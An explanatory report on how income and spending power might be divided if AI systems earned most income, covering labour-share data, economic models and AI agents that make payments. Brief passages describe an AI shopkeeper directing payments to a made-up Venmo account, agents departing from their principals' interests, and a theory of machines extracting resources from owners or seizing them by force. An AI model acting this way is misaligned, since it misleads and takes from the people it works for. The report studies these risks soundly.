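# Who would control spending if AI systems earned most income, and whether people would still be paid

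## How money reaches people, and what changes when AI systems earn it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some work that people used to do for pay, and several of the companies that build them are trying to make systems that could do nearly all paid work. If they succeeded, buyers would still pay for goods and services, but most of that money would no longer be paid out as wages. How much of it reached people would depend on who owned the AI systems' earnings, who decided how to spend them, and whether any law or agreement required the owners to share some of them.

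Nobody has shown that AI systems will earn most income, and economists' models predict different effects on wages as AI advances toward that point. The accounting is simpler and starts with how people get money today.

### Wages, property and transfers

People get money by working, by owning things that bring in income, such as shares, land or a flat to let, and by receiving transfers, which are payments made without asking for work or goods in return. Transfers usually come from governments and include state pensions, child benefit and unemployment pay. A government can hand out only what it has taxed, borrowed or earned on its own assets, so transfers move income around without adding to the total.

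The labour share is the part of total income that goes to people for their work; the capital share goes to the owners of assets. *Ücretin GSYH’deki payı Türkiye’de %34,5, dünyada %53* (Kıvanç, 2026) reports a world average labour share of about 53% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year), using data from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The share is 71.1% in Switzerland, 62.9% in Germany, 55.8% in the United States and 51.3% in China. It is already less than a third in Ireland (29.6%), because foreign multinationals book large profits there, and in Qatar (27.5%), because the country sells gas.

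These percentages depend a good deal on definitions. The ILO's figure covers employees' wages, benefits and social contributions, plus the part of self-employed people's income that comes from their own labour, as Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains. For the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) leaves out government, non-profit organisations and households, and the Bureau assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. It put the labour share of nonfarm business output at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A Commerce Department measure, which compares employees' pay and benefits with all domestic income, was 49.6% in the same quarter, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting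 the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. The Commerce Department counts the income of many partners in law firms and hedge funds as profit, which lowers its figure. A gap of two or three points between measures therefore means little, but both American series are at record lows.

Each source of income reaches a different set of people. Wages reach the most working-age adults, though far from all. The ILO projects that 186 million people, about 4.9% of the world's labour force, will be out of work in 2026 (Lennon, 2026). Property income reaches far fewer people, because a household with no shares, land or pension fund gets nothing when profits rise. American companies' pre-tax domestic profits reached a record 13.2% of domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. Firms with few staff make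 much of this profit. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about six times as much as the retailer Walmart in 2025 with fewer than a tenth as many employees, or roughly sixty times the profit per employee. Rising share prices lifted many workers' retirement accounts, as the Hindustan Times article notes, but in proportion to what those workers already held. Transfers go to people who qualify through conditions such as age, disability or lost work, and a legislature can change those conditions.

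### Four roles that usually belong to one person

An employee does the work, receives the payment, owns the money and decides how to spend it. The law has long allowed these roles to be divided among different people, though they seem like a single thing called earning because one person normally has them all. A company treasurer decides how to spend money she does not own. A shareholder owns profits from work that other people did. A child actor does the work while a trustee holds the fee.

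An AI system can fill these roles in different combinations. When a company runs a program that translates documents, the program does the work, but customers pay the company, which owns the money. If the company lets the program spend up to 50 dollars a day on rented computing power, the program also authorises some of the spending but still owns nothing. The company is its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts and whose money it handles. If customers' payments go instead to a digital wallet whose key only the program holds, the program receives the money and controls it in practice, but a person or company still has the legal claim to it. The law would have to change for the program to own the money as well.

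In this report, an *AI earner* is an AI system whose work someone pays for, regardless of who owns the payment. Spending power is the ability to direct goods and resources to a use by paying for them. The AI earner can have it, its principal can have it, or neither can. Once AI systems do most of the work, we can no longer tell who has the money by looking at who did the work.

### One hundred units of income

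In a small example, an economy of 100 people produces 100 units of income a year. The people earn a total of 10 units in wages, split evenly, and AI systems earn the other 90. Five of the people own the AI systems, unless the arrangement gives ownership to somebody else. Any tax on AI earnings is shared equally among all 100 people.

| Arrangement | Held by people | Held by AI systems | Income of a person who owns no AI system |
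|---|---|---|---|
| Five people own the AI systems, no tax | 100 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Five people own the AI systems and pay a 20% tax on their earnings | 100 | 0 | 0.28 |
| A public fund owns half the AI systems and pays out everything | 100 | 0 | 0.55 |
| The AI systems keep their earnings and pay a 20% tax | 28 | 72 | 0.28 |

If the AI systems are privately owned and untaxed, people hold all 100 units, and the five owners get 18 each on top of their wages. If a public fund owns half the systems, it collects 45 units, or 0.45 per person, and the five private owners still get 9 each. If the AI systems own what they earn and pay a fifth of it in tax, the state collects 18 units, and people hold those 18 plus their 10 in wages.

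The totals and the last column rank the arrangements differently. People as a group hold far less when the AI systems keep their earnings, yet a person with no machines is nearly three times better off than under untaxed private ownership. At a given tax rate such a person gets the same 0.28 whether five rich people or the machines keep the remaining 72. The difference shows up later, in what the holders do with it. People can give money away, leave it to their children, vote to tax it again or spend it on other people's services. Machines might spend it on more machines. (The 10 units of wages already include whatever any buyer, human or machine, pays for human work, so the 72 does not trickle down a second time.)

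A smaller share of income can also be a larger amount. If the same economy had produced only 10 units before AI, with 6 going to wages, each person would have earned 0.06, so 0.10 would be a raise. Whether that raise let people buy more would depend on prices, because the five owners could outbid everyone else for land and anything else that machines cannot make more of.

Most proposals for sharing AI income use one of three devices. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Universal basic capital gives each person income-producing assets, often with limits on selling them. A sovereign wealth fund, or public wealth fund, is a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for services or dividends. The public fund in the table is a sovereign wealth fund that pays a UBI. If the government had instead given each person a hundredth of the fund's holdings,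 the same 0.45 would arrive as property income. To stop it, a later government would have to tax or seize the assets, which is harder than cutting a budget item.

### Whether wages would fall that far

The example assumes that wages shrink to a tenth of income. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) work out when something like that would happen. They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task people can. They treat all human work as many small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, but machines can do only those that need less computation than a certain level, called the frontier. The frontier advances exponentially, on the pattern of Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of some holds back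 total output.

Wages then depend on whether people or machines are scarcer. Write K for the stock of machines and other capital and L for the supply of labour, in units that do equal amounts of work on any task both can do. While machines can do less than K/(K + L) of all tasks, people are the scarcer input. They work only on tasks machines cannot do, and a unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital. Above that threshold, too few human-only tasks remain to occupy everyone, so some people have to work on tasks that machines can also do, and the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns. The threshold is half of all tasks when there is as much capital as labour, and ten elevenths when there is ten times as much. In one of Korinek and Suh's calculations, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and from about 83% they fall by about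 85%.

Saving tends to raise wages, because every new machine makes people relatively scarcer. If harder tasks never run out, the result depends on whether automation or capital accumulation is faster. With the parameter values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formulas yield turning points at 9% and 18% a year. While the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 9% a year, wages grow forever, and faster automation makes them grow faster. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, capital cannot accumulate fast enough to keep up with automation, and wages fall to the return on a machine and stay there. If instead even the hardest human task has a finite difficulty, machines can do every task after a finite time, and wages collapse no matter how much anyone saves.

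In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year, and wages nearly keep up. If machines instead master every task within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the 20 years are over, while output goes on to grow by 18% a year. If machines take only five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth simulation, AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around year nine, when capital has caught up. The five-year and 20-year schedules are assumptions that Korinek and Suh took from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so the results are not evidence of when these changes would happen.

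In one extension, production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as minerals. Capital then eventually stops growing, and wages end up equal to the machine's return even if hard tasks never run out. In another, society reserves some jobs for people although machines could do them, such as priest or judge. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", and enough of them would keep labour scarce and wages rising. The 10 units of wages in the example could come from such jobs.

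Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs recombine old tasks, in reply to the usual objection that technology has always created new jobs. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what is wanted, drafts, reads the result and judges it, and people did all of that before. This is a good answer if machines that can do the separate tasks can also do them in any new combination, which Korinek and Suh assume in their model.

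More important for who gets paid, the model has a single household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, that household does not run short of money, because it also collects the machines' earnings. If the household were split into five owners and 95 others, the result would be the first row of the table.

The labour-market evidence of late 2026 is mixed. The American labour share is at its lowest on record, down from 63.9% at the start of 2000, a figure that Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) takes from an older edition of the series. But the decline began in the 1970s, and economists have blamed globalisation, weaker unions, dominant firms and lower taxes on capital as well as technology. Human Resources Online's *Global labour income share continues to decline* reports that nearly 40% of the worldwide fall measured by the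 ILO came in the pandemic years 2020 to 2022, mostly before generative AI was in wide use. Demand for workers has not collapsed either. American employers had 7.52 million vacancies in September 2026, and layoffs were little changed at 1.6 million, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, told the Wall Street Journal that AI could already be lowering the labour share without destroying jobs, since it can do some tasks of highly paid workers, who may then have to take lower-paid jobs. The collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is in real pay, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that real hourly compensation rose 1.0% over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026. By December, however, economists expected hourly earnings to be trailing inflation.

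## A model economy in which machines earn and spend alongside people

In Korinek and Suh's model, the household owns every machine, so people receive whatever the machines earn. An earlier model, in Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), drops that assumption and treats people and machines alike. Both work, both use up part of what the economy produces, and either could end up with most of it.

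*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an account of this work from the Darden School of Business, where Korinek taught, follows a textbook in defining such an agent as a computer system that acts autonomously, senses its surroundings, acts on them and has goals. The agent need not be conscious, and Korinek notes that an entity can take up resources without being conscious.

### One equation for work and one for spending

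Economists usually count a loaf of bread as consumption and a replacement processor as investment, because the economy is supposed to serve people, with machines as its tools. Korinek calls both absorption, meaning the resources an entity uses to maintain, improve or multiply itself. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, and the economic function is the same.

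In each period, people supply an amount of work L_h and machines supply L_m. A_h and A_m measure how much a unit of each kind of work gets done. Production also needs T, a factor that nobody can reproduce, such as land or energy. Together they determine output:

Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T)

People absorb X_h of total output Y and machines absorb the rest, X_m, so X_h + X_m = Y. Each population grows in the next period if each member absorbs more than a subsistence level, and shrinks if each absorbs less.

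The last step comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until food runs short. Births in rich countries have instead fallen as incomes rose, but his argument fits machines better, because a firm keeps adding servers as long as they earn more than they cost to run.

The model counts electricity that a company buys for a data centre as absorbed by the data centre, so it does not require machines to have bank accounts. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, sorted the American national accounts for the second quarter of 2018 this way. He counted consumption (68% of GDP) as human absorption and investment (18%) as machine absorption, and split government spending (17%) between the two. These add up to more than 100% because the country imported more than it exported. Korinek thinks 18% is far too low, because firms record most of their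 spending on computer systems as a running cost rather than as investment. But investment also includes houses, which people live in, so the figure is a poor guide to how much AI systems absorb.

### When machines help people and when they crowd them out

Korinek's absorption frontier shows every combination of people and machines that the economy could support permanently. If machines are not very productive, each additional one reduces the number of people the economy can support, because it takes land or energy they could have used. If machines are productive enough, the first ones produce more than their own upkeep, and the surplus supports additional people. Past a certain number, adding even these machines reduces the number of people the economy can support.

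Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, works out where machines become worth having when they can replace human work entirely. Output in this version is T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α), where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of land. If a person needs s_h to subsist and a machine needs s_m, people gain from having machines only when

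(1 − α) × A_m/s_m > A_h/s_h

To cover the cost of its upkeep, a machine has to do considerably more work than a person with the same upkeep. This is because each additional worker, human or machine, shares the same land with everyone else and so adds less than the average worker produces. If half of all income goes to landowners, the machine has to do more than twice as much work per unit of upkeep as a person.

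Some easy numbers show how much then depends on ownership. Let α be one half and let there be 100 units of land, so that output is the square root of land times effective work. A person and a machine each need one unit of output a year, and a machine does the work of four people. The economy then settles at one of these points:

| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
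| People (no machines exist) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| People | 133 | 67 | 200 |
| People and machines, half each | 93 | 218 | 311 |
| Machines | 0 | 400 | 400 |

The second row shows what Korinek calls the human maximum, where each machine earns exactly its upkeep and people get everything else. He describes this as either people owning everything or the machines being "emancipated but broke". Of the 133 units that people absorb, 33 are wages and 100 are rent on the land. One person's work earns a wage of 0.25, a quarter of what a person needs to survive.

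In the third row, the economy is more than 50% larger, yet it supports fewer people than it did before there were any machines. This is because half of the rent goes to maintaining and building machines, not because anyone was attacked or dismissed from a job. A human landlord who spent all of his rent on machines would have the same effect, so legal ownership by people protects other people only if the owners spend money on them.

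### What decides each side's share

An economy's position on the frontier depends on who controls its resources. Korinek lists two ways machines can gain control under ordinary property law. They can start with resources of their own, or accumulate them by being more productive than people or waiting longer to spend. Some AI agents already hold small sums of money, though usually on someone else's behalf.

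Machines can also gain resources outside the market. A sufficiently intelligent system could get more from its owners than they meant to give, much as a company's managers can use inside knowledge to pay themselves more than shareholders would like. Korinek calls such gains agency rents. The cruder method is force. His example is a computer virus, which uses other people's computers without paying.

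Korinek sees large technology companies as early cases, because they absorb growing amounts of money while their shareholders have little control. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because when a company reinvests its profits, its shareholders still own the larger company and can sell their shares to buy food.

His model also implies that if machines keep getting more productive, both the human wage and the number of people fall toward zero in the long run, unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that people stay at the human maximum, with machines acquiring no property of their own. The second is that machines have no use for any of the irreproducible inputs to human goods. The third is that machines need some product that requires human work.

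The second condition is unreliable because data centres compete with farms for land and with homes for electricity. The third fails under full automation, when machines can do every paid task at least as cheaply as people, unless machines buy some things because a person made them. If neither condition holds, people would have to rely on ownership.

### Who would buy the products

The last row of the table has no human customers, and a common objection is that such an economy could not work. The futurist Martin Ford argues that if jobs stop giving consumers purchasing power, something else will have to, or demand will fail. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, takes the argument from an Al Jazeera report and explains that households with less income spend less, so businesses lose customers. If Ford were right, people would have a valuable guarantee,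 because companies would have to support payments to the public to have anyone to sell to.

Korinek's model offers no such guarantee. The 400 machines produce 400 units a year and use all of them on electricity, repairs and replacements. A chip factory can sell to a data centre, which sells computation to a mining company, which sells copper to the chip factory. All three have paying customers without selling anything to a person. Korinek considers it a fallacy that demand has to come from humans.

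Ford's argument does apply to particular companies. A supermarket cannot replace its shoppers with data centres, so it would have good reason to lobby for a basic income. But if the supermarket went out of business, companies that serve machines could take over its land and electricity supply.

The model cannot show that the change would go smoothly, because the equation X_h + X_m = Y assumes that somebody absorbs all the output, which fails to happen in a recession. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, has studied what it would take for AI to shrink the economy. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the rich would have to reach a hard limit on what they want to buy and also leave the rest of their money uninvested. Imas considers that combination very implausible, and Patel thought it absurd that owners of powerful AI would see no reason to build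 more data centres. Neither denied that many workers could lose their jobs quickly, and those workers could have nothing to spend even while output kept growing.

### One hundred units of energy

Machines whose spending keeps sellers in business also compete with people for goods. Suppose an economy has a fixed supply of 100 units of energy a year. If people and machines each spend 100 dollars on it, the price settles at 2 dollars a unit and each group gets 50 units.

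Machine spending then rises to 900 dollars, while people still have 100. With 1,000 dollars spent on 100 units, the price rises to 10 dollars a unit, and people get 10 units. Their money income is unchanged, but they get four fifths less energy than before.

People's share of the energy equals their share of the spending on it, which has fallen from a half to a tenth. To get their 50 units back at the current supply, they would need to spend 900 dollars, as much as the machines. They could also get 50 units without spending more if the economy could produce 500 units, because the price would return to 2 dollars. So the example applies only to things whose supply cannot keep up with machine budgets. Good land near cities is probably one of them, but energy may not be.

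The example also assumes that people own none of the energy. If they owned all of it, they would receive the 900 dollars and could keep as much energy as they liked.

A loss of this kind might not show up in ordinary inflation figures. Korinek expects the goods machines use to get cheaper faster than the goods people consume, which take more human labour to produce. An average price index could fall because computing had become nearly free, even as rent and heating took up more of a household's income every year.

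### Paying for the human touch

People might still want human work even if machines never bought any. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that this demand would sustain a substantial part of the economy. His relational sector consists of goods and services that buyers value partly because a person provides them, including teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and handmade clothes.

Imas argues that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people can buy all they want of them and have money left over. Richer people want different things, many of which involve other people. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were on farms, and now fewer than 2% are, because people can eat only so much and they spent their gains on other things. Imas cites an estimate by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between sectors, with changes in relative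 prices explaining the rest. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education.

In an experiment with Graelin Mandel, he also asked people to bid for art prints, varying how many copies existed and whether AI had helped make them. Being the only copy raised a print's value by 44% if it was human-made, but by only 21% if AI had helped make it. In his earlier experiments with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that randomly chosen others couldn't get it. These results support the idea that people like exclusive things and find AI products less exclusive. But art is a favourable case, and the experiments provide little evidence about whether a patient would pay more for a human nurse than for an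 equally good machine.

*Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell for the research group Forethought, shows that a mild taste for human work could in principle be enough for it to receive most spending. Suppose the benefit a person gets is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human work. Machine-made goods can then provide up to ten units of benefit and human work at most one. With L fixed at 1, human work gets about 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and nearly 99% when K is 10. Its share rises because an extra machine-made good becomes worth almost nothing to people who already have so many, while human work stays as scarce as before.

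Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall toward zero. Beaches and historical artefacts will stay scarce too. Lawsuits, marketing and wars can absorb any amount of machine work, because each side wants more than its rival. Human-made experiences also take time, and people give up more by spending an evening with a merely good singer when they could do something extraordinary instead. Above all, inventors keep finding new things for people to buy. As Trammell told Patel, a Mongolian in 1400 who imagined unlimited yurts, yogurt and horses might have concluded that his descendants would spend everything on singers. They found other things to buy, and the share spent on singers stayed negligible.

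Imas replies that he claimed only that the relational sector would stay large, not that labour's total share would hold up. He points out that education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. But those workers also do much that no machine can yet do, so we can't tell from their number how many jobs would survive solely because buyers want a person present. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to settle the question, and suggested asking buyers how much extra they would pay to keep a person in each part of a service.

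Even if Imas is right about tastes, the wages depend on people having money to spend. In the earlier economy of 100 units, suppose people spend a tenth of their income on one another's work and the rest on what machines produce. If people own all the AI systems, they receive 90 units from them. That supports 10 units of wages, because people's total income is then 100 and a tenth of it pays for human work. If the AI systems keep their earnings and pay a 20% tax, people receive only 18 units from them, and wages drop to 2. (The earlier table kept wages at 10 in both cases, which would require the machines to buy the human work that people could no longer afford.)

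If people spend a fraction r of their income on human work and receive D from property and transfers, their wages total D × r/(1 − r). A stronger preference for human company raises r and therefore wages, but for any given r, wages are proportional to D. With r at one half, for example, 90 units of D would support 90 units of wages, and 18 would support 18. People can pay one another with the same money many times, but some of it leaves with each round because they also need to buy food and electricity.

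Machines with budgets of their own would probably not make up for lost spending on human work. Imas told Patel he saw no reason to expect a fully autonomous AI to prefer dealing with people. Rich humans may not make up for it either. Patel observed that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which builds data centres. Trammell added that people who never tire of accumulating capital save more than others and could end up with most of the wealth. Imas answered that such people would spend more if the returns on capital fell. This is plausible, but it depends on their running out of profitable machines to build.

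### When stronger agents have no reason to buy

If machines buy nothing from people, a person who buys from them may never get the money back. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) model this possibility in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*. In their model, a few agents, human or AI, pass around a fixed stock of money. Each splits its spending between its own products and those of others in proportions that never change. A given buyer always gets the same benefit from each dollar spent on a given seller. The agents care only about their average benefit in the very long run, so they must consider where their money goes after they spend it.

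With two agents, trade happens only if each gets at least twice as much benefit per dollar from the other's products as from its own. Suppose the agents start with 50 cents each, and each gets 1 unit of benefit per dollar from its own products and 1.8 from the other's. If both spend everything on each other's products, each gets 0.9 per round. If one starts buying only from itself while the other keeps buying from it, it ends up with the whole dollar and gets 1 per round. This would leave the other with nothing, so the other also starts buying only from itself. Each then keeps its 50 cents and gets 0.5 per round, less than if they had kept trading. If the other's products gave more than 2 units per dollar, each agent would get more than 1 per round from trading, so neither would gain by switching.

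Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI agents and two weaker humans, where the AI agents offer every buyer more per dollar than the humans can. The AI agents therefore have no reason to buy from the humans, and a human who bought from the AI agents would steadily run out of money. In every equilibrium, the humans trade only with each other or produce for themselves, so they gain nothing from the AI agents, however capable those agents are.

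This result depends heavily on fixed benefits per dollar. In an ordinary market, people whose work found no buyers would lower their prices until somebody wanted it. Trammell relies on that kind of trade when he argues that wages could rise in absolute terms even after machines can do everything people can. The model also has no dividends, taxes or transfers to return money to people, and its agents never prefer a benefit today to one in the distant future. Cai and colleagues leave impatience, a growing money supply and jointly controlled agents to later work. Unlike Korinek's model, theirs includes nothing irreproducible, so people who stop trading with machines are no worse off than if the machines did not exist. People cannot withdraw so easily if both sides need the same land.

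### Korinek's three policies

Korinek traces the danger to the scarcity of things that nobody can reproduce, and he lists three policies that could protect people from it.

A subsistence income would give people a regular allocation large enough to live on, and better technology might reduce the amount they need. The allocation would have to follow the prices of what people need. In the energy example, a fixed payment of 100 dollars buys 50 units at first and 10 later. A government could pay for the increases by taxing land or energy, whose value rises with machine demand, though if an AI system ran the government, it would also set the tax.

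A human reservation would give people restricted property rights over some resources. If the law reserved 50 of the 100 units of energy for people and barred them from selling to machines, people would have their 50 units however much the machines could spend. The bar on sales matters because a person short of money might otherwise sell a permanent right for one good year. But reservations also reduce output. In the land example, output is 200 when people own all the land and 400 when machines do.

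Governments could also steer which technologies get developed. They might favour machines that use less of the land and energy people depend on, or products that still need human work. To do this well, they would have to judge, before companies build an invention in large numbers, whether it will compete with people for scarce resources.

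## AI agents that already earn and pay, and whose money it is

In Korinek's model, the machines need not make payments themselves. Some AI agents now do, choosing a seller and paying from a budget that a person or company has given them. The sums are mostly small, but these agents already have some of the power to spend money that still legally belongs to that person or company.

### One payment from budget to settlement

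In the earlier example, a translation company let its program spend up to 50 dollars a day on rented computing power. Suppose the program pays through x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released in 2025. The name refers to code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s but hardly anyone used.

The company first opens a digital wallet, puts stablecoins (tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar) in it and lets the program sign payments from it. When the program requests an hour of computing from a server, the server returns code 402, a price and an address to pay. The program signs an authorisation for that amount and repeats its request. The server, or a go-between called a facilitator, checks the signature and submits the transfer to a blockchain, and the server then provides the computing.

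The company funded the wallet and set a spending limit in advance, so nobody there approves this purchase. The limit has to come from the wallet software, because x402 only carries the payment. Without a limit, the program can spend everything in the wallet. The basic protocol has no equivalent of a card chargeback, so if the program pays a fraudster, the company bears the loss unless it can recover the money from the seller or has a contract that makes someone else pay.

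Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, keeps more evidence of what the buyer agreed to, using signed digital records called mandates. If the buyer is present, the agent fills a basket and the buyer signs for those goods at that price. If the buyer is absent, the agent relies on an intent mandate signed in advance, for example for two concert tickets costing no more than 200 dollars in total, and buys when it finds a match. In that case the buyer has approved a rule but never sees the basket. The card network and the bank also receive a mandate showing that an agent took part and whether a person was present.

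AP2 supplies evidence for disputes, but existing law and card rules determine who pays for a mistake. In the United States, a credit card holder owes at most 50 dollars for unauthorised use, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority does not count as unauthorised. If the agent spends 400 dollars on the tickets, the signed limit helps the buyer show that the agent exceeded its authority. If it spends 190 dollars on seats behind a pillar, the buyer probably has to argue with the seller. Congress wrote these rules to cover people who borrow or steal cards, so it is uncertain how courts will apply them to software.

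### A shop run by Claude

In 2025 Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs let one of Anthropic's Claude models run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who paid through the app Venmo. According to Anthropic, Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

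Claudius lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru that cost $15 online. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave discounts to people who argued for them. For a while it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up.

The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and attributes the improvement to newer models, better tools and a rule that Claudius must research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius could now create payment links and collect customers' money by itself before it ordered anything. But Anthropic gave it no way to make payments, so that it would always check with a human before buying.

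Anthropic also installed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, and Cash ruled that all financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash's management. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, so approval by a second AI added little protection. Human colleagues caught some of what both agents missed, such as a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 American law forbids.

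Cash reported that the shop took in $408.75 of revenue on one day. Claudius couldn't keep any of it, because the shop's profits and losses belonged to the companies behind the shop.

At Andon Market, its shop in San Francisco, Andon Labs has since given an agent called Luna far more practical control than Claudius had. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Labs post written by the shop's AI, lists a bank account, procurement and hiring among the things the agent has access to. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. If the wages stopped, the workers would have a claim against Andon Labs, not Luna.

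### Sixty-nine agents with 100 dollars each

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded on behalf of the company's employees without consulting anyone. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with a $100 budget. Over a week, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The agents never held any of this money. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each employee a gift card worth $100 plus the value of what they had sold, minus the value of what they had bought. Someone who sold a bike for $65 and bought nothing would have received $165. Because one employee's sale was another's purchase, trading could not change the total of $6,900, only how it was divided among the employees and who ended up with which goods.

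One agent also bought a gift for itself, choosing 19 ping-pong balls for $3 after an employee called Mikaela told it that it could spend up to $5. Anthropic keeps them in the office "on behalf of Claude". Legally, they presumably belong to Mikaela, whose budget paid for them, or to Anthropic, so Claude would have no claim if somebody took them home.

The employees did not know that Anthropic was also testing whether a better agent got better deals. It ran the market four times, though only one run led to real exchanges. In two of the runs, Anthropic randomly gave each person an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus closed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, the same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus sold it and cost $2.45 less when Opus bought it. The median price was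 $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. These were colleagues trading cheap household goods, and people might check more carefully if an agent were selling their house. Still, an owner can lose money through a weak agent without any payment looking wrong.

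An AI buyer may also make choices that its principal wouldn't. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues showed language models pairs of descriptions of the same consumer product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model. The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than human readers did. If shopping agents behave this way, a seller who writes her own advertisements will lose customers to one who uses AI to write them. Human shopkeepers can use AI for this too, and the experiment tested only wording, so it gives no evidence that AI buyers would favour businesses run by AI systems.

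### Taxing income that an agent chose

Agents can also affect how much the people they act for earn, for instance by accepting shifts for a delivery driver. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) studies how to tax a worker whose agent makes such choices. The income is still the worker's, but deciding how to tax it is difficult because the government cannot tell from it whether a change in her working hours has helped or harmed her.

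In the standard theory, a worker with productivity θ who supplies labour ℓ earns y = θℓ, and the government sees only y. She chooses her hours, working until the pay for another hour is worth only as much to her as the free time. If a slightly higher tax rate makes her work a little less, the change in hours hardly affects her welfare, because she was almost indifferent about the last hour. The government can therefore focus on the money the tax takes from her and the revenue it raises.

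An agent can break this link. Suppose a driver earns $20 an hour and keeps $15 after a 25% tax. Her agent, which a delivery platform designed to fill shifts, has booked so many hours that she would value resting during the last one at $18. If a tax rise leads the agent to drop that hour, she loses $15 and gains rest worth $18, so she is $3 better off. If the agent had booked too few hours, she might value that rest at only $12, and dropping the hour would leave her $3 worse off. In both cases, the tax office sees her earnings fall by $20.

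Zhang and colleagues measure the difference with what they call an execution wedge:

ξ = U_c × (1 − T′) + U_ℓ/θ

U_c is the benefit from one more dollar of spending, T′ is the tax rate on the last dollar earned, and U_ℓ is the effect of one more hour of work on the worker's welfare, which is negative. The wedge divided by U_c is −15 cents per dollar earned for the overworked driver, +15 cents for the underemployed one, and zero for people who choose their own hours. A higher tax rate therefore has an extra benefit if agents overwork people and an extra cost if agents find them too little work. A government that knows only a range for the wedge can still calculate a range for the effect of a small tax reform.

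To see how agents might behave, Zhang and colleagues had five AI models choose from menus that showed weekly hours, income after tax, unmet need, fatigue and an overall score. The 4,500 runs used different worker profiles, tax schedules and instructions. When told to serve the worker faithfully, every model chose the highest-scoring option every time. When given conflicting objectives, Claude mostly kept to that option, GLM mostly moved down from it, a small GPT model mostly moved up, and Qwen moved in both directions. The upward moves by GPT and Qwen were mostly for lower-income profiles.

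So two cities could have identical income figures even if agents overworked the poor in only one of them. Nobody has shown that this happens in any city. The models were also given a score, which helped them. When they had to apply a formula instead, their choices of the best option agreed much less. An agent working for a real driver would have to guess what her rest is worth.

### Agents that run out of money

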